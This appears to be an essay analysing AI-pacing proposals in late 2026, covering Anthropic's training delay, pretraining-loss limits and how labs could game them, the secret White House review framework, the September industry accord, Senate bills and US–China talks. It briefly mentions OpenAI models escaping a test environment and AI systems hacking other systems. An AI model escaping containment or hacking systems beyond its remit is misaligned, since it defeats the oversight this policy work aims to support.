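If each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before, requiring researchers to use the old model for another 14 days delays them by about 2.3 days, because the new model would have let them finish the same work in about 11.7 days. A single trial of the rule would therefore achieve little, but as a permanent practice it would add up to two weeks of delay after six models. The delay is also longer when each model is a bigger improvement on the last, which is when people would most want to slow down.

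The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, but it praised the waiting period and called his post "a step in the right direction". Its larger objection is that Anthropic's goal is too modest. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China allows, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would again be making that judgment itself.

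### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

A promise to slow down means more if everyone can measure the pace of development. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed measuring it with pretraining loss, a number developers already track, and published OpenAI's own figures going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

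Pretraining teaches a model to predict text one piece at a time. To measure the loss, researchers give the model text it has not seen and look at the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub> are those probabilities, then

loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*.

A lower loss is better. A model would have a loss of about 1.39 if it gave each correct piece a probability of one quarter, and about 1.10 if it gave each a probability of one third. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or 4 and 3 in these examples.

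Pachocki suggested that labs could individually adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to go below a given level until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a set milestone. Because each lab would bind only itself, this may be legally safer than a joint agreement to stop.

OpenAI's figures show why somebody might want such a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, which OpenAI had measured on unseen material from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February, roughly seven times as fast. By this measure, OpenAI's two-week pause and Altman's talk of pacing came during the company's fastest improvement on record.

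Loss has some advantages as a measure. It is a single number that doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit on loss could therefore take effect before a dangerous model was finished, whereas the tests that Hassabis proposed come shortly before release. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a concrete number is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

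But much of what makes recent models capable doesn't show up in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A company that had promised not to go below GPT-4o's loss could have built o3 without breaking that promise.

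According to Lorica, Anthropic itself warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Labs could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Anthropic's six-week delay has the same weakness, and a much longer delay would too.

Pachocki had already acknowledged other difficulties. Companies' loss figures are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could cheat deliberately. They say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give almost no probability to any word containing a Z, so its measured loss would be much higher than its abilities warranted.

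Larsen and colleagues conclude that a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI development. They would accept it as one part of a larger system. This seems right, and the other parts would have to include a way to measure automation. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but perplexity measures what a model has learned, not whether people or AI systems designed it. The measurements Anthropic published in September are more relevant to that question.

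The exchange did produce one clear case of a company following its rival. Labs rarely publish their loss curves, but Kaplan published one after Pachocki did, writing that he was "responding in kind." Publishing a curve gives up some secrecy but doesn't require delaying a model.

### Commercial motives

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest offering on record, which raised $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei announced the delay, and the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Given that rise, skeptics can reasonably ask how much the company sacrificed by delaying.

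The rise doesn't prove that the delay was a marketing exercise. Investors may have been reacting to rumors from the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. They may also have thought that a company with better security would be worth more. The 7% rise does suggest that investors did not expect the six-week delay to hurt the business much, which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's low estimate of the delay's effect.

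Others object to Anthropic's whole strategy. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day of the market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety, spoke to them.

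Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a company at the frontier adopts responsible practices and competitors copy them to keep up. He says that when people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and that after a few have, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

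Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then running two races at once and drawing others into both. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still raise standards without being in the lead, though less effectively. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, and given this concession he thinks the race for capability is a bad trade. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says it doesn't always.

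The record since September partly supports both of them. Anthropic admitted evaluators, moved staff and delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals. It also kept releasing models after the first essay. About two weeks after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, the company published a safety report for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, with an estimate that progress had already sped up at least 1.5 times. Amodei could fairly reply that pacing, as he defines it, never meant halting training, but that definition would also let a company keep its promise to pace while its models improved faster every month.

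## What governments did after July 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had announced no program to build the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* asked for. President Trump rejected calls to slow AI down, and his officials refused to publish their rules for reviewing new models. A late September meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, produced the closest step to what the signers wanted, but it concerned AI incidents rather than the pace of development.

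### The White House's reply

The White House does not seem to have answered the petition directly. CNN's wire story the next day includes statements from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from the administration. Trump did speak about slowing down in September, but he was responding to Amodei's first essay, which went much further than the petition.

On 13 September, reporters at Donald Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him about slowing AI development. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Later that month, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the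 views of other leaders, even Xi Jinping.

Trump rejected something the petition's signers had not requested. A president could want to win the race and still pay for research on verification, in case the country needed it later. His confidence that the feared events won't happen counts against preparing for them, but he gave no reason for that confidence.

His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave a fuller answer on Fox News on 20 September. He said that a company that believed its technology was unsafe could simply stop without being forced to, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. Steven Sinofsky had made the same point about the petition in July. The signers' answer still applies, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals.

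Kratsios also said that the government already had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. He presumably meant measures like the June export order, which had let research inside the companies continue.

The day before, Trump had promised to do nothing that would choke off progress in AI. He also announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control. It might help after another Hugging Face breach, but the signers wanted a way to gain time before an emergency.

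### The review framework stays secret

The June executive order required officials to write a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their models before release. They finished it by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

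The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A few days later the government handed over 132 pages of records, but the AI critic Gary Marcus found that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

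Protect Democracy narrowed its request that month. It now asked for the framework, the government's legal authority for it, the documents naming the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused the entire request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

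Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list of withheld documents, which covers 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page file dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". To withhold it, officials cited the exemptions for classified information, for information that other laws protect, and for privileged internal documents. The last exemption usually covers advice that officials receive before making a decision, so it is an odd reason to withhold a framework they had described as complete.

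Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well on them. But it could explain its legal authority without revealing any test questions.

The secrecy also makes the framework less useful for pacing. A company would find it easier to hold back if it knew its rivals faced the same rules, but it can't know this if the rules are secret. Other governments can't copy or join a system whose rules they haven't read. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, wrote that the new process could influence how companies develop advanced AI as well as how people use it. If so, the framework may affect development more than the June order suggests, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

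By November, the Commerce Department's testing center, which OpenAI had wanted Washington to strengthen, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A tester that reports to political staff will find it harder to persuade a company, or China, that its results are neutral, although the center was never fully independent of the president, who already controls the Commerce Department.

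### The September accord

On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of several technology companies, including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with him. Duball lists its main points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, and give its oversight staff enough power to keep the models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators will assess the company, and an independent committee of its board will review reports on its controls.

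The administration announced no way to enforce any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding". When a reporter asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The vice president presented the day as proof that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

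The signers disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished. The accord's text supports both readings because it says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

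Unlike earlier company promises, the accord committed Meta and xAI, the American developers least likely to join an agreement to slow down, to outside evaluation alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. If their evaluators get the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, the companies will find it easier to check on each other. However, the commitment doesn't mention the speed of development. It also makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely", whereas the petition argued that companies can't solve this problem one at a time.

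Trump also gave a practical reason for self-policing, saying it was very hard for somebody from outside to get into models this complex. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic that same month, so this is hard but evidently possible when a company cooperates.

### Congress

The Senate Commerce Committee held bipartisan talks in September about a law on AI risk. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. On 14 September, Altman welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" but said OpenAI would not wait for one (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said OpenAI now wrote a safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe, before any training run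 it expected to increase capabilities significantly.

OpenAI's support is some evidence that it wanted a federal law, but weak evidence that it wanted to slow AI development. Critics complained that the talks might produce rules that would not stop anyone.

The talks had not produced a bill by 29 September, when Democratic Senator Mark Warner tried a faster route. He asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the vote but fails if a single senator objects. As Roll Call describes it, the bill would have:

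- created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers;
- required developers to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release;
- required them to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

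Warner's bill would have been stronger than the June framework because companies would have had to comply. Its review would still have depended on a planned release, so, like the framework, it was weak on internal research. The board's security standards might have reached further, since they could have covered test environments like the one OpenAI's models escaped from.

Republicans held different views. Josh Hawley, who had ruled out an antitrust exemption for the companies, called that day for mandatory testing before release. The two positions are consistent if he trusts a government rule more than a deal among competitors. Thom Tillis wanted first to find out which "self-imposed regs" the industry would accept.

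The House was less active. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. After the White House lunch, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise legislation. He said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. His point is a fair warning against writing technical details into law, but it applies less to a law that creates an agency and lets it update them.

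Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves. He wanted Congress to take up AI between the November election and the new year. Neither Warner's bill nor Cruz's talks appear to have produced a law by early December.

### The proposals for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the act would cover systems people already use. The choice of precursor traits is important because listing too few might miss dangerous systems, while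 listing too many could make ordinary products illegal.

Also in November, according to Reason, Casar said that a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. This is closer to the petition, whose signers were particularly worried about automated research but asked only for the means to control its pace.

| | The petition | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Casar's narrower ban |
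| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Develop tools for pacing | Prohibit superintelligence and its precursors, and pause advanced development | Prohibit recursive self-improvement |
| When limits would begin | Not stated | Once the act is law | Once a future law takes effect |
| Who acts | The US government, supporting an international effort | Congress and a new department | Congress |
| Position in early December 2026 | No program announced | Introduced but not law | A stated priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027 |

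A ban on recursive self-improvement would need a precise definition. Anthropic's strict definition from June would make the ban cover something no company had yet built, while Amodei's looser one from September would make it cover much of what the leading labs do every day. A workable law would have to draw a line between the two and give inspectors a way to tell whether a company had crossed it. Casar's ban would therefore depend on the measuring tools that the petition requested, even though the ban goes much further than the petition.

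In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so he and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs in January.

### China and the Trump–Xi summit

The Next Web reported that when the petition appeared, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that in September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow its AI development. But in the same week, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. Amodei's hope for limited cooperation depends on fears like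 this.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The White House said that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Both sides also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The announced results did not include a limit on AI development or a plan to verify one.

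An incident channel would help if, say, an American model broke into a Chinese company's computers and Beijing had to decide whether this was an attack. It would not slow the research that produces such models, but it could still be a first step. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles nine years later. Few of the petition's signers would think there is that much time to agree on limits for AI.

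Kratsios had said before the summit that talks with China should focus on avoiding shared risks. An administration with that view could fund joint work on verification without conceding that anyone should slow down. Doing so would nearly grant the petition, and the new dialogue would be an obvious place to start.

### Paris and the United Nations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

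The United States and China, which had authority over nearly all frontier developers, stayed out, as did Google and Meta. Six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had agreed at the White House to outside evaluation, so they were apparently willing to make such a promise to Trump but not to an international group. Their reasons may have had little to do with safety, since a company that depends on the US government's goodwill might hesitate to join an initiative that the government avoids.

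On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He can't compel any country to negotiate. Even if governments met his deadline, they would finish in November 2027, about two months before the end of the 18-month period in which Hassabis expected open models to gain dangerous abilities that no government could control.

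Allied governments also depend on the companies' cooperation. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. King Charles planned to bring AI executives and British officials together to discuss principles for responsible development. It is easier to agree on principles than on access to the models, but Britain could hardly help verify a slowdown without that access.

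### Enforcement of safeguards

Other authorities acted on AI safety without trying to control the pace of development. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI*. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

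### Did anyone build the tools?

The petition left "technical and governance tools" undefined, but a system for pacing AI development would need at least the parts in this table.

| Part of a pacing system | Closest government step after July | Did it supply the part? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting and locating AI chips | No new system announced in response to the petition | No |
| Reports on large training runs | Warner's bill, which concerned models nearing release | No |
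| Inspectors inside companies | The September accord's outside evaluators | Partly; the companies promised it, and nobody can penalize them for refusing |
| A measure of automated research | None announced; METR's estimate came from a private arrangement with Anthropic | No |
| A body that can order a slowdown | Warner's board or Sanders and Casar's department | No; neither bill is law |
| A way for governments to coordinate | The US–China channel and dialogue, and the Paris Call's alerts | Partly; they concern incidents and discussion, with no shared limit |

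The review framework is at least partly classified, so secret work could change some of these answers. But other countries must be able to see a tool for international pacing before they can rely on it, so a secret tool would not yet be what the signers requested.

On any ordinary reading, the petition's request failed. Four months later, nobody in government had announced money, staff or a timetable for developing the tools. The administration could argue that it did support an international effort, because the petition's wording is loose enough for a dialogue with China to count.

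No government tried to limit the pace of frontier research, so these months don't show that government-led pacing failed. They also provide no evidence about whether inspectors could catch a company that cheated, or whether a legal limit would hold. The September accord didn't test voluntary slowdown either, because none of the six companies promised to go slower.

The months after July provide evidence about two predicted weaknesses of the government route: its slowness and the discretion it gives officials. If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it roughly doubled while Congress was still discussing whether to require tests. The US government did build a process for reviewing models, but it kept the rules from the public, and an administration with the power to slow research could keep its rules secret too.
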